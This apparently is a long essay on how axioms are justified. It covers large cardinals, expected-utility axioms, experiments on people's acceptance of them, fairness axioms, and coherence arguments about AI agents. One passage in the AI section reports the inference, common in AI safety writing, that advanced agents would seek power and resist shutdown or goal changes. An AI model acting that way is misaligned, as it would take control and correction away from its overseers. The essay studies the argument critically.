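Large cardinal axioms assert the existence of infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Gödel thought the concept of set supported the smaller ones, because it suggests that one can always continue forming sets. For the larger ones, such as measurable cardinals, he knew only of extrinsic reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) describes the use of such axioms in the theory of definable sets of real numbers as the strongest current example of extrinsic justification.

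This theory involves an infinite game in which two players take turns naming whole numbers, and the resulting sequence represents a real number. The first player wins if this number belongs to a set fixed in advance. The set is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not determined, but one can still assume that all sets with a certain kind of definition are. *Believing the Axioms. II* (Maddy 1988) quotes leading supporters of this assumption who denied that it was self-evident or that anyone had direct intuitions about it. They argued from its consequences, for example that all these sets have a well-defined length and that none of them is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis.

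In the mid-1980s, Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin derived the assumption from large cardinal axioms. This gave the assumption whatever intrinsic support those axioms have, and its consequences became evidence for the axioms. Barton and colleagues note that, conversely, the assumption implies that comparable large cardinals exist in certain smaller models of set theory. These connections seem to be better evidence than a list of pleasing results, because the two theories began with different questions.

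Mathematicians have also been able to check some predictions of large cardinal axioms. In 1970, Martin showed that if there is a measurable cardinal, then all Borel sets, which one can build from intervals in countably many steps, are determined. Five years later he proved their determinacy from ZFC alone.

Martin tried to refute another of his predictions, which concerns Turing degrees. These rank sets of whole numbers by how hard they are to compute. Martin proved that, if the relevant games are determined, any suitable collection of degrees must contain either all the degrees above some point or none of them. He had studied such collections for five years and was sure that one would violate this rule, but for each one he tried, he found a proof from ZFC that it obeyed. This result and the one about Borel sets are evidence even for sceptics, who can verify both without accepting the new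 axioms.

### Doubts about both kinds of justification

An axiom can seem obvious and still be false. It once seemed obvious that every property determines a set, but the property of not being a member of itself does not determine one. A set of all sets with this property would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

People may also find an axiom obvious only because they are used to it. Set theorists now usually defend ZFC by appeal to the iterative conception, on which sets form in stages from the members available at earlier stages. Barton and colleagues point out that a full account of this conception appeared only in 1967 and 1971, decades after the axioms. On an older conception, a collection is a set unless it is too big. That conception supports replacement but makes it doubtful that the subsets of any set form a set, while the iterative conception supports the claim about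 subsets but makes replacement doubtful. Students who learn what a set is from the axioms will naturally think that the axioms follow from the concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry avoids self-evidence because the statements that all mathematicians find self-evident would yield little more than a very weak arithmetic. It instead compares how evident two statements are, which people agree on more often. For example, a difficult theorem of David Hilbert's in algebra is equivalent, given only weak background assumptions, to the claim that a certain ordering has no infinite descending sequence. That claim becomes clear on reflection. Similarly, the axioms of a uniqueness theorem can give a reason to accept the formula if they are more evident than the formula itself.

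Consequences are not a neutral test either, because fruitfulness alone does not determine which of two incompatible axioms to adopt. The axiom of constructibility, which says that every set appears in a hierarchy built up by definitions, is very fruitful. It settles the continuum hypothesis and many other questions. But it also implies that there are no measurable cardinals, so it is incompatible with the axiom that one exists. Gödel called constructibility a natural completion of the axioms in 1938 and later rejected it because it makes the universe of sets as small as possible.

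In a 2011 book, Maddy answered that mathematical depth is not a matter of taste. In reply, Barton and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, in which mathematicians rated the same proof very differently on every dimension, including how useful it was. The study covered a single proof, so it is weak evidence about axioms. Consequences may also matter more to some people than to others. In a 2000 mailing-list discussion, *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?*, one contributor agreed that set theorists have goals that make adding large cardinals compelling, and that mathematicians in other fields do not yet have such goals.

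Barton and colleagues doubt that one can separate the two kinds of justification. Zermelo, for instance, treated the success of the axiom of choice as a sign of its self-evidence. They propose that justified axioms are those that best explain the theorems mathematicians already accept. Venturi (2019), in *On the naturalness of new axioms in set theory*, also finds the distinction hard to apply, and wants justification to take account of how set theory developed. Bagaria and Ternullo (2023), in *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection*, still use the distinction, but they assess the abstract principles that motivate large cardinals separately from the mathematical statements that express them. This is useful because a vague idea can be part of a concept even when no precise version of it is. In the theory of the Shapley value, for example, "consistency" has two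 precise versions that lead to different formulas.

Historical arguments seem to justify axioms by both their content and their consequences. But the test for circularity is usually enough to judge a uniqueness theorem, since passing it requires only a reason to accept the axiom that does not depend on the formula.

### Axioms of rationality

Transitivity and independence pass this test fairly well. "Better than" seems to work like "taller than", so transitivity is plausibly part of its meaning. The usual argument for independence is that prizes which never occur together cannot affect each other's value, and this can be stated without mentioning expected utility.

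Authors usually adopt continuity for convenience, because it allows a single number to represent the value of each outcome. Few people have an opinion about whether a set of mixtures is closed. Eagle limits his account of mathematical intuition to basic arithmetic, set theory and parts of geometry, because people have intuitions about these subjects without mathematical training. By a similar standard, transitivity has intuitive support but the topological versions of continuity do not. This lack of support matters because two such versions together imply completeness, which many people reject when they consider it directly.

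Judgements about particular cases can also count against an axiom. Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. We give up a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot accept, and an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls later applied this method to ethics and called its result reflective equilibrium.

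Leonard Savage described an adjustment of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he derived expected utility from his own axioms. When he first considered Allais's problem, he took the certain prize in one choice and the riskier option in the other, as many people do, which violated a version of independence. He then treated each option as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and wrote down what each ticket would pay. In both choices, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he picked, and the other 11 gave him either a sure prize or ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. He preferred the sure prize, so he switched to the safer option in the second choice and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

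Savage compared this to buying a car. A buyer might pay another $94 for a radio because the amount seems trivial next to the price of the car. He realizes that he has made a mistake when he considers that he would never spend $94 on a radio for a car he already owned.

Allais drew the opposite conclusion. He thought a reasonable person can attach special importance to certainty, so he kept the choices and rejected independence. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything in Savage's table but object that it omits a difference between the two choices. An unlucky ticket means having given up a guaranteed fortune in only one of them. Defenders of independence can reply that regret over this should be part of the description of the outcome, in which case the choices no longer violate the axiom. But if one may add any such feeling to an outcome, independence does not rule out any choices.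 It needs a limit on which differences between outcomes count, and the axiom itself does not supply one.

Savage's table is biased toward independence because it lists the results by ticket, which invites people to compare the options ticket by ticket, as independence requires. A list of prizes with their total probabilities would draw attention to the certain prize. Savage's change of mind shows that independence can be persuasive on reflection, but not that everyone who reflects will agree. Keeping the original choices also doesn't lead to a contradiction, unlike the assumption that every property determines a set.

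### When the formula is the reason for its axioms

If people accept axioms because they yield a formula, the uniqueness theorem cannot then support that formula. Suppose instead that someone considers each of three axioms by itself and is 95%, 90% and 90% confident in them, and that the axioms are jointly equivalent to a formula. The probability that at least one axiom is wrong is at most 5% + 10% + 10% = 25%, so this person should be at least 75% confident in the formula. If they were only 30% confident in it before, the theorem gives them a reason to become more confident in the formula or less confident in one of the axioms.

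Now suppose that their only reason for accepting the third axiom is that it leads to the formula, so they are also 30% confident in the axiom. The probability that at least one axiom is wrong could then be as high as 85%, so the theorem implies only that they should be at least 15% confident in the formula. They are already 30% confident in it, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

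When an axiom is adopted only for convenience, the theorem supports only what the remaining axioms imply. If convenience is the only reason for continuity, the other axioms support the lexicographic utilities of Hausner's theorem, which include ordinary expected utility as a special case. Choosing expected utility may be sensible, but the other axioms do not require it.

Extrinsic justification works better in set theory because large cardinal axioms imply far more than the results that recommend them. If the known consequences of an axiom are good evidence for it, the axiom can be evidence for new consequences, as with a scientific theory. But an axiom recommended only by one formula cannot provide additional evidence for that formula. For instance, an engineer might accept Shannon's grouping axiom because of the coding theorem. This is a legitimate reason, and Shannon himself thought that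 the implications of his definitions would justify them. But the coding theorem already supports entropy directly, so deriving entropy from an axiom accepted because of that theorem adds no further support. An axiom with successful applications elsewhere does add support, because those applications are evidence that does not depend on the formula.

A uniqueness theorem can still be useful even if it doesn't support its formula. Schlimm argues that axioms are also tools for discovery, and Cantù (2023) lists teaching and the analysis of concepts among their functions in *What is axiomatics?*. A theorem also shows what one would have to give up to reject a formula. Zermelo proposed to assess what would be lost by rejecting the axiom of choice by separating the theorems that need it from those that do not.

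William Thomson described the purpose of axiomatic work in economics in *On the Axiomatic Method and Its Recent Applications to Game Theory and Resource Allocation* (2001). A study begins with a class of problems and some desirable properties of solutions. The aim is to describe all the rules that satisfy various combinations of these properties, and to identify the combinations that no rule satisfies. To show that none of the axioms is redundant, one gives, for each axiom, a rule that violates only that axiom. On this view, the properties don't have to be self-evident, and a list that allows many rules can be as informative as a list that allows only one.

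For example, the theorems about bargaining show that an arbitrator who accepts efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance can choose a solution other than Nash's only by violating the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though they do not show that Nash's solution is fair.

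## Experiments on whether people accept the axioms

If an axiom is self-evident, people who understand it should accept it and want to correct any of their choices that violate it. Economists and psychologists have tested this mainly for the axioms of expected utility. Much of their work starts from two choice problems that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### Allais's two choices

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of French francs.

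| | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe option | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Choice 1, risky option | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Choice 2, safe option | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Choice 2, risky option | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Allais claimed that very prudent people take the safe option in choice 1 and the risky option in choice 2. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can do this. Preferring the safe option in choice 1 means that

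u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring the risky option in choice 2 means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which contradicts the previous result.

To see that independence is the axiom violated, let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In both choices, the safe option includes an 11% chance of 100 million, and the risky option includes an 11% chance of playing L. The other 89% is the same for both options: 100 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2. By independence, this shared 89% can't affect the ranking, so a person who prefers 100 million to L must take the safe option both times, and a person who prefers L must take the risky one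 both times.

Mongin points out that this argument also treats an 11% chance of playing L as the same as a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. One could reject that step instead, but Allais seems to have accepted it.

Mongin also argues that Allais meant his example to show how a rational person may choose, not how people actually choose. A violation alone doesn't show that someone rejects the axiom. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) found that monkeys also violate independence, and they presumably haven't considered the arguments for it. Experimenters therefore have to find out what people think of their choices once they know about the axiom.

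### Arguing with the subjects

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave business executives decisions designed to produce violations of the axioms. He then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) write in *Reconsidering mistakes* that this early work suggested people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. They also note that such studies had small samples, weak or no incentives, and an experimenter who often guided the revisions. With such guidance, an executive might well change an answer just to agree with the experimenter.

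In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices. Those who violated independence then read Savage's argument for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked people how much they agreed with the arguments.

The choices in the 1974 experiment were hypothetical, but Bayle and colleagues cite a 2024 replication by Humphrey and Kruse, in which 147 people chose between lotteries for real money. Before reading an argument, 60 of them violated independence. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of these switched to obeying it. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading Allais's argument. The number of people violating independence barely changed, from 60 to 61.

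Savage's argument changed the choices of a larger share of its readers, but many of those choices were easier to change. Half of the 32 people it persuaded had violated independence in the direction opposite to Allais's, a pattern that nobody seems to defend. The two kinds of violation were about equally common at first, but after the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Reflection seems to have led some people to correct careless violations of independence and others to violate it deliberately.

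### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, each axiom, stated as a general rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Subjects could apply the rule to their choices or choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. The subjects then chose among actual lotteries. Whenever they violated a rule they had accepted, they could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

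Besides transitivity and independence, there were four other axioms:

- Dominance: choose the lottery with the higher chance of beating each possible amount.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose an option from three, still choose it when one of the others disappears. (This is the one-person counterpart of Nash's axiom.)
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both does not change which one you choose.
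- Consistency: make the same choice when the same question comes up again.

| Axiom | Subjects who accepted it | Violations by these subjects | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
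| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, subjects both changed their choices and dropped the axiom, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.)

Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Among those who accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, subjects resolved 47% of the conflicts by changing their choices and 13% by dropping the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often regard their violations as mistakes, as Savage regarded his own.

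This conflicts less with Slovic and Tversky's result than it may seem. The 47% average combines axioms with very different results, and the figure for independence is only 34%. In the 2024 replication, Savage's argument led 53% of the people who read it to obey the axiom, so by this measure independence did better there.

The experiments differ mainly in who could change their minds and in which direction. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then violated it, so subjects whose choices already obeyed independence could not switch to Allais's pattern. In the replication, 31 people made that switch. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects also read no argument against the axioms, and people reading a rule about coloured circles are unlikely to think of how they would feel if they gambled away a sure fortune.

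Allais's choices directly violate branch independence, which follows from independence, because his two pairs of options differ only in what the shared 89% chance pays. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects corrected 12 of their 22 violations of branch independence and never dropped the axiom. This is some evidence for Savage's side, but all 22 violations came from a single question.

### Correcting a mistake or just being consistent?

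People may change a choice to match a rule because they have just accepted it, whatever its merits. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B to choose the mixture that contains B. Only about 10% of subjects accepted these opposite rules, so subjects weren't accepting every rule they were offered.

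The revisions are less reassuring, because much of the revision toward independence may reflect a wish to be consistent, or confusion. In an online experiment with 500 people, 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite. When their choices conflicted with the rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whichever rule it was.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom, allowing for repeated choices by the same subject. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite. For some other axioms, very few subjects had accepted the opposite rule (only 5% for consistency), so a difference would have been hard to detect.

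They also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. Of these, 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its opposite, which suggests that many people did not think hard about the rules. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The effect remained, but it was much weaker than in the laboratory.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who leave violations of independence uncorrected reject the axiom, but also that they may fail to recognize the violations, because rules about mixtures are hard to apply. Informed rejection is evidence against calling independence self-evident. But if people don't understand how the axiom applies, their choices are little evidence of how it seems to those who do. Even then, the axiom is not obvious in the everyday sense if students can't recognize when their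 own choices violate it.

One result counts against the second explanation. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a cognitive reflection test were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this correlation is hard to interpret. Still, if independence became obvious on reflection, one would expect more reflective people to favor it more often.

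Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to meet these criticisms. They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the axioms look good by comparison, and let everyone revise everything, including choices that violated nothing. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, with lotteries that gave people a possible reason to violate each axiom. One of their tests of dominance was this choice:

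| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 gives only a 38% chance, so dominance requires choosing lottery 1. But in the last column, a person who chooses lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that lottery 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated lottery.

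The share of subjects who accepted an axiom at the start ranged from about 40% to just over 80%, depending on the axiom, which is a wider range than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject corrected it and endorsed the axiom in the end, and intentional if the subject kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it in the end. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Of the roughly half of subjects they could classify, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made only mistakes and 52% intentionally violated at least one axiom.

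These figures probably overstate how many people have a considered objection, because someone who never understood an axiom could also keep violating it and decline to endorse it. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries likely to provoke regret, and Nielsen and Rehbeck chose theirs to produce as many violations as possible, so neither experiment shows how often people violate the axioms in ordinary life.

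Such data can help to justify an axiom. Subjects who accept transitivity don't usually do so because it leads to expected utility, so their acceptance passes the test for circularity. It doesn't show that the axiom is correct, since people can agree on something false, such as the principle that every property determines a set. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment also did not test continuity or completeness, which are among the most important assumptions. It did not test completeness because subjects had to choose one lottery each time and could not express indifference or a lack of preference.

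### Dividing money

Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested Nash's bargaining axioms in 1974 by having pairs of students bargain over money. The pairs split a dollar equally when they could divide it freely, and still did so when one player could receive no more than 60 cents. This fits the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped player only 37.5 cents, if both players valued money linearly.

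In a third version, the players divided chips that were worth twice as much to one of them as to the other. On the same assumption, scale invariance requires an equal division of the chips, because changing the value of one player's chips only rescales that player's utility. But the pairs equalized the money, giving twice as many chips to the player whose chips were worth less.

The results violated scale invariance but not independence. The egalitarian solution, which gives both players the same gain, fits all three versions. However, money gave the students an obvious way to compare their gains, which Nash deliberately left out of his theory, so the result is weaker evidence about bargains where no such comparison is available. Splitting a dollar equally is also such a familiar custom that the pairs may not have considered the 60-cent limit at all.

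In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2022) studied Shapley's axioms by asking people with no stake in the outcome to divide money among three others. These observers knew how much each group of recipients could earn together. A mixture of equal division and the Shapley value described their decisions well. The 2020 version of the paper reports that the same kind of mixture fitted the data in three treatments, but the context could affect the weights.

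Such mixtures violate only one of Shapley's axioms, the one about null players. They also satisfy the weaker version of Young's monotonicity axiom, so the observers' decisions fit a different list of axioms.

Other games have produced larger departures from the Shapley value. In two crowdsourced experiments with 75 and 74 people, the researchers varied what each of three players could earn alone. Participants gave these individual earnings much more weight than the Shapley value does. Their divisions violated additivity and the null player axiom but satisfied some weaker monotonicity axioms.

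The failure of the null player axiom matters most for the claim that the Shapley value is the fair way to pay people. An observer may think everyone deserves something for taking part, or may dislike giving someone nothing. Neither reason applies to the features of a lending model, so someone who uses the Shapley value to explain the model's scores can keep the axiom.

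## Coherence arguments about AI agents

Many people violate the axioms of expected utility, some of them on purpose. A well-known argument about AI predicts that sufficiently advanced machines will not. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2007, when he claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's need to avoid "vulnerabilities". Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most widely read version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, reconstructed the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

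- An agent that one cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
- So one can represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument. They often infer from it that such agents would seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

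### Losing something for nothing

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and they pay a cent to have pineapple instead. They then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one cent less. This is called a money pump, and a trader can repeat it until the person runs out of money.

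Someone who foresaw all the offers would keep the pineapple, because accepting the onion would lead back to mushroom. But Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives pumps against agents who violate any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and these pumps are meant to work even if the agents know every offer in advance.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone with certain beliefs would accept even though it guarantees them a loss. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. They would pay one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

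Yudkowsky also describes a pump for a version of Allais's choices. Suppose a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. They face a coin toss, and if they lose it they get nothing. If they win it, they get the certain $1 million if a switch is set to A, or the 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B.

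The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a cent to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, A now gives a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to A.

The most convincing of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, and a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If he pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten more machines, he saves one life instead of 30. Apart from complications with large purchases, he must act as if he put the same price on a life in every spending decision. However, the administrator in this example has a complete ranking of outcomes from the start, by the number of lives saved.

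### What the cited theorems prove

Yudkowsky called his examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and referred readers to mathematicians' theorems for the proofs. Thornley looked up the theorems people usually cite and did not find the first premise in any of them.

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The agent maximizes expected utility |
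| Savage | Preferences satisfy similar axioms, without given probabilities | The agent maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |
| Dutch book | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss |
| Cox | Plausibility satisfies certain axioms | Plausibility is probability on another scale |
| Complete class | Preferences in each possible situation are complete and transitive | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some probabilities |

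Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Cox's theorem also constrains only beliefs.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the premise, and Yudkowsky considers it the real argument. Suppose someone has to get dressed without knowing whether it will rain.

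| Clothing | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | 4 | 1 |
| Shirt | 0 | 5 |
| Thin jacket | 1 | 2 |

Tossing a coin between the raincoat and the shirt gives an average of 2 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, so the coin toss dominates the jacket. The jacket also fails to maximize expected utility for any probability of rain, because it is at least as good as the raincoat only if rain is at most 25% likely, and at least as good as the shirt only if rain is at least 75% likely. Wald's theorem shows that these two failures are connected.

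But the table already contains a single utility for each result. If the person couldn't rank being dry and uncomfortable against being wet and comfortable, the table couldn't be written. The theorem derives the probabilities from the absence of dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

According to Thornley, Omohundro's derivation has the same gap because it assumes that preferences without cycles must rank every pair of options. The student in the earlier example has no cycle in their preferences, yet cannot rank law against either of two teaching jobs. Thornley adds that Omohundro ignored continuity.

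Some commenters found Thornley's title misleading. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions are open to doubt. This commenter also thought hardly anyone believed that every advanced AI would maximize expected utility exactly, since a very powerful system could violate an axiom in some case that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying the weaker claim that any agent that fails to maximize expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

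The commenters have a point about the word "theorem". These results do constrain an agent whose preferences are already complete, and the complete class theorem constrains it strongly. But they give no reason to expect an agent's preferences to be complete.

### A money pump for preferential gaps

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences in 1997. Let A be the better-paid teaching job, A− the ordinary teaching job and B the job in law. The student prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either teaching job.

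The student starts with an offer of A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against the student's preferences, but making both leaves the student with A− instead of A.

Thornley points out that the student need not make both swaps. He proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A student who has given up A will then refuse A− and keep B.

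He also proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy excluded an option X because X is worse than some refused option R, and the only alternative, Y, was worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than R, so an agent that foresaw a choice between X and Y would have taken R.

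Gustafsson relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the part of the decision tree still ahead. The student does not prefer B to A−, so swapping B for A− cannot be irrational. Since the whole sequence is irrational, the mistake must have been to give up A. Gustafsson uses this result to construct a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel every step.

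Thornley answers that a claim about AI needs a different principle, namely that advanced agents' choices will not in fact depend on the options they have turned down. An agent that follows his policy is a counterexample to that principle. The reply is good because the policy requires little more than memory, and an agent that would lose something by ignoring the past has a reason to remember it. The reply also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

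Remembering refused options may not be enough, however. John Wentworth suggested in 2019 that agents with gaps in their preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer. Thornley notes that this fails when the student starts with A− and can swap it for B and then B for A. The student refuses the first swap and keeps A−, although A was available. Thornley's policy, read literally, also allows the student to stop at A−, because the student hasn't turned anything down yet. To avoid the loss, the student has to compare whole plans in advance and rule out any that leads to something worse than another would.

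### Would an agent gain by completing its preferences?

Later in 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Such an agent is like a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The members might all do better if they agreed in advance on how to weigh their goals against each other.

Suppose the student cares about income and helping people, cannot weigh one against the other, and will get one of two offers with equal probability. One would raise income by 3 and lower helping by 1, and the other would lower income by 1 and raise helping by 3. The student gains nothing by turning down every offer that lowers either one, but can expect to gain 1 in both by deciding in advance to accept whichever offer comes.

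Someone who adds the two scores would also accept either offer. This is true more generally, for much the same reason as in the complete class theorem. If no mixture of the available plans is better than a given plan on both scores, that plan maximizes some weighted sum of the two.

A defender of incomplete preferences can accept this argument and still leave some options unranked. The student already prefers a plan of accepting either offer to one of refusing both, because it is better in both respects. To carry out that plan, the student must commit to it but need not rank all careers. Different decisions could also lead to plans with different weights, and then no single utility function would describe them all.

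This defence weakens as the plan covers more of the agent's life. An agent that planned its whole future at once, and avoided every dominated plan, would act as if it had one set of weights. Few agents could make such a plan, but the further ahead an agent plans, the fewer gaps would show in its behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore seems stronger than the money pump, at least for gaps that come from conflicting goals.

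### Hammond's decision trees

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility without mentioning money pumps. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives an AI-written summary of the paper that Hammond approved. Hammond considered a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice in every finite decision tree, and required two things of it:

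- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a choice doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

Behaviour that meets these requirements follows a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Hammond added continuity as a separate premise to get expected utility. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he later allowed infinitely small probabilities and obtained a lexicographic form of expected utility.

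Completeness seems to follow from little more than the requirement that the rule accept at least one option. If the rule accepts both of two options, the theorem counts them as equally good. Grilo notes that an agent that found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way. That is true of a single pair, but Hammond's requirements rule out incomparability once a third option is slightly better than one of the two, as three decision trees with the same jobs show.

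- The student can take law or go on to choose between the two teaching jobs. Ordinary teaching is never acceptable against better-paid teaching, so by consequentialism it cannot be an acceptable result in any of the trees.
- The student can take ordinary teaching or go on to choose between law and better-paid teaching. Since ordinary teaching is not acceptable, the student must go on, and then both other jobs are acceptable.
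- The student can take better-paid teaching or go on to choose between law and ordinary teaching. Law has to be an acceptable result, so going on must be acceptable. But by consistency, ordinary teaching is then acceptable too, which is a contradiction.

Thornley's policy avoids the contradiction by violating consistency. In the last decision tree, a student who has turned down better-paid teaching no longer accepts ordinary teaching. So Hammond's theorem cannot show that an agent who follows this policy is making a mistake, unless there is an independent reason to ignore refused options.

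Other requirements on sequences of choices have weaker implications. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, defended three that are each equivalent to betweenness for an agent that maximizes a continuous and monotone preference relation over lotteries. Betweenness, which is weaker than independence, requires that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. As with the Shapley value, the result depends on which of several plausible consistency conditions one chooses.

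### Agents that choose their successors

An agent might also be able to build another agent or rewrite itself. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think similarly in that respect. An agent that accepts any result above some threshold is not stable in this sense, because it might build a maximizer if it expects the maximizer's results to be above the threshold.

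A forum post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, turns this idea into a theorem. It calls an agent consequentialist if the list of lotteries on offer determines the agent's choice probabilities. When a stable agent picks a successor, the results must be the same as if it had picked one that acts as the agent itself would.

Independence follows almost directly. Suppose the agent would choose lottery A over lottery B, and it has to appoint a successor who will face that choice with probability 30% and otherwise get C. One candidate would choose A and the other B. Choosing between the candidates amounts to choosing between a mixture of A with C and the same mixture of B with C. A stable agent appoints the candidate who would choose A, so it must prefer the mixture that contains A.

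The theorem does not derive continuity, so the agent's utilities are lexicographic, as in Hausner's theorem, although the post calls this expected utility maximization. Completeness comes from the definition of a consequentialist, under which only the current list of lotteries matters and the agent cannot take account of options it has turned down. An agent that follows Thornley's policy is therefore not a consequentialist in this sense, but it could still appoint a successor with the same preferences and pass on its memory. It would be stable in the ordinary sense, but the theorem would not apply to it.

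### Caring about what might have happened

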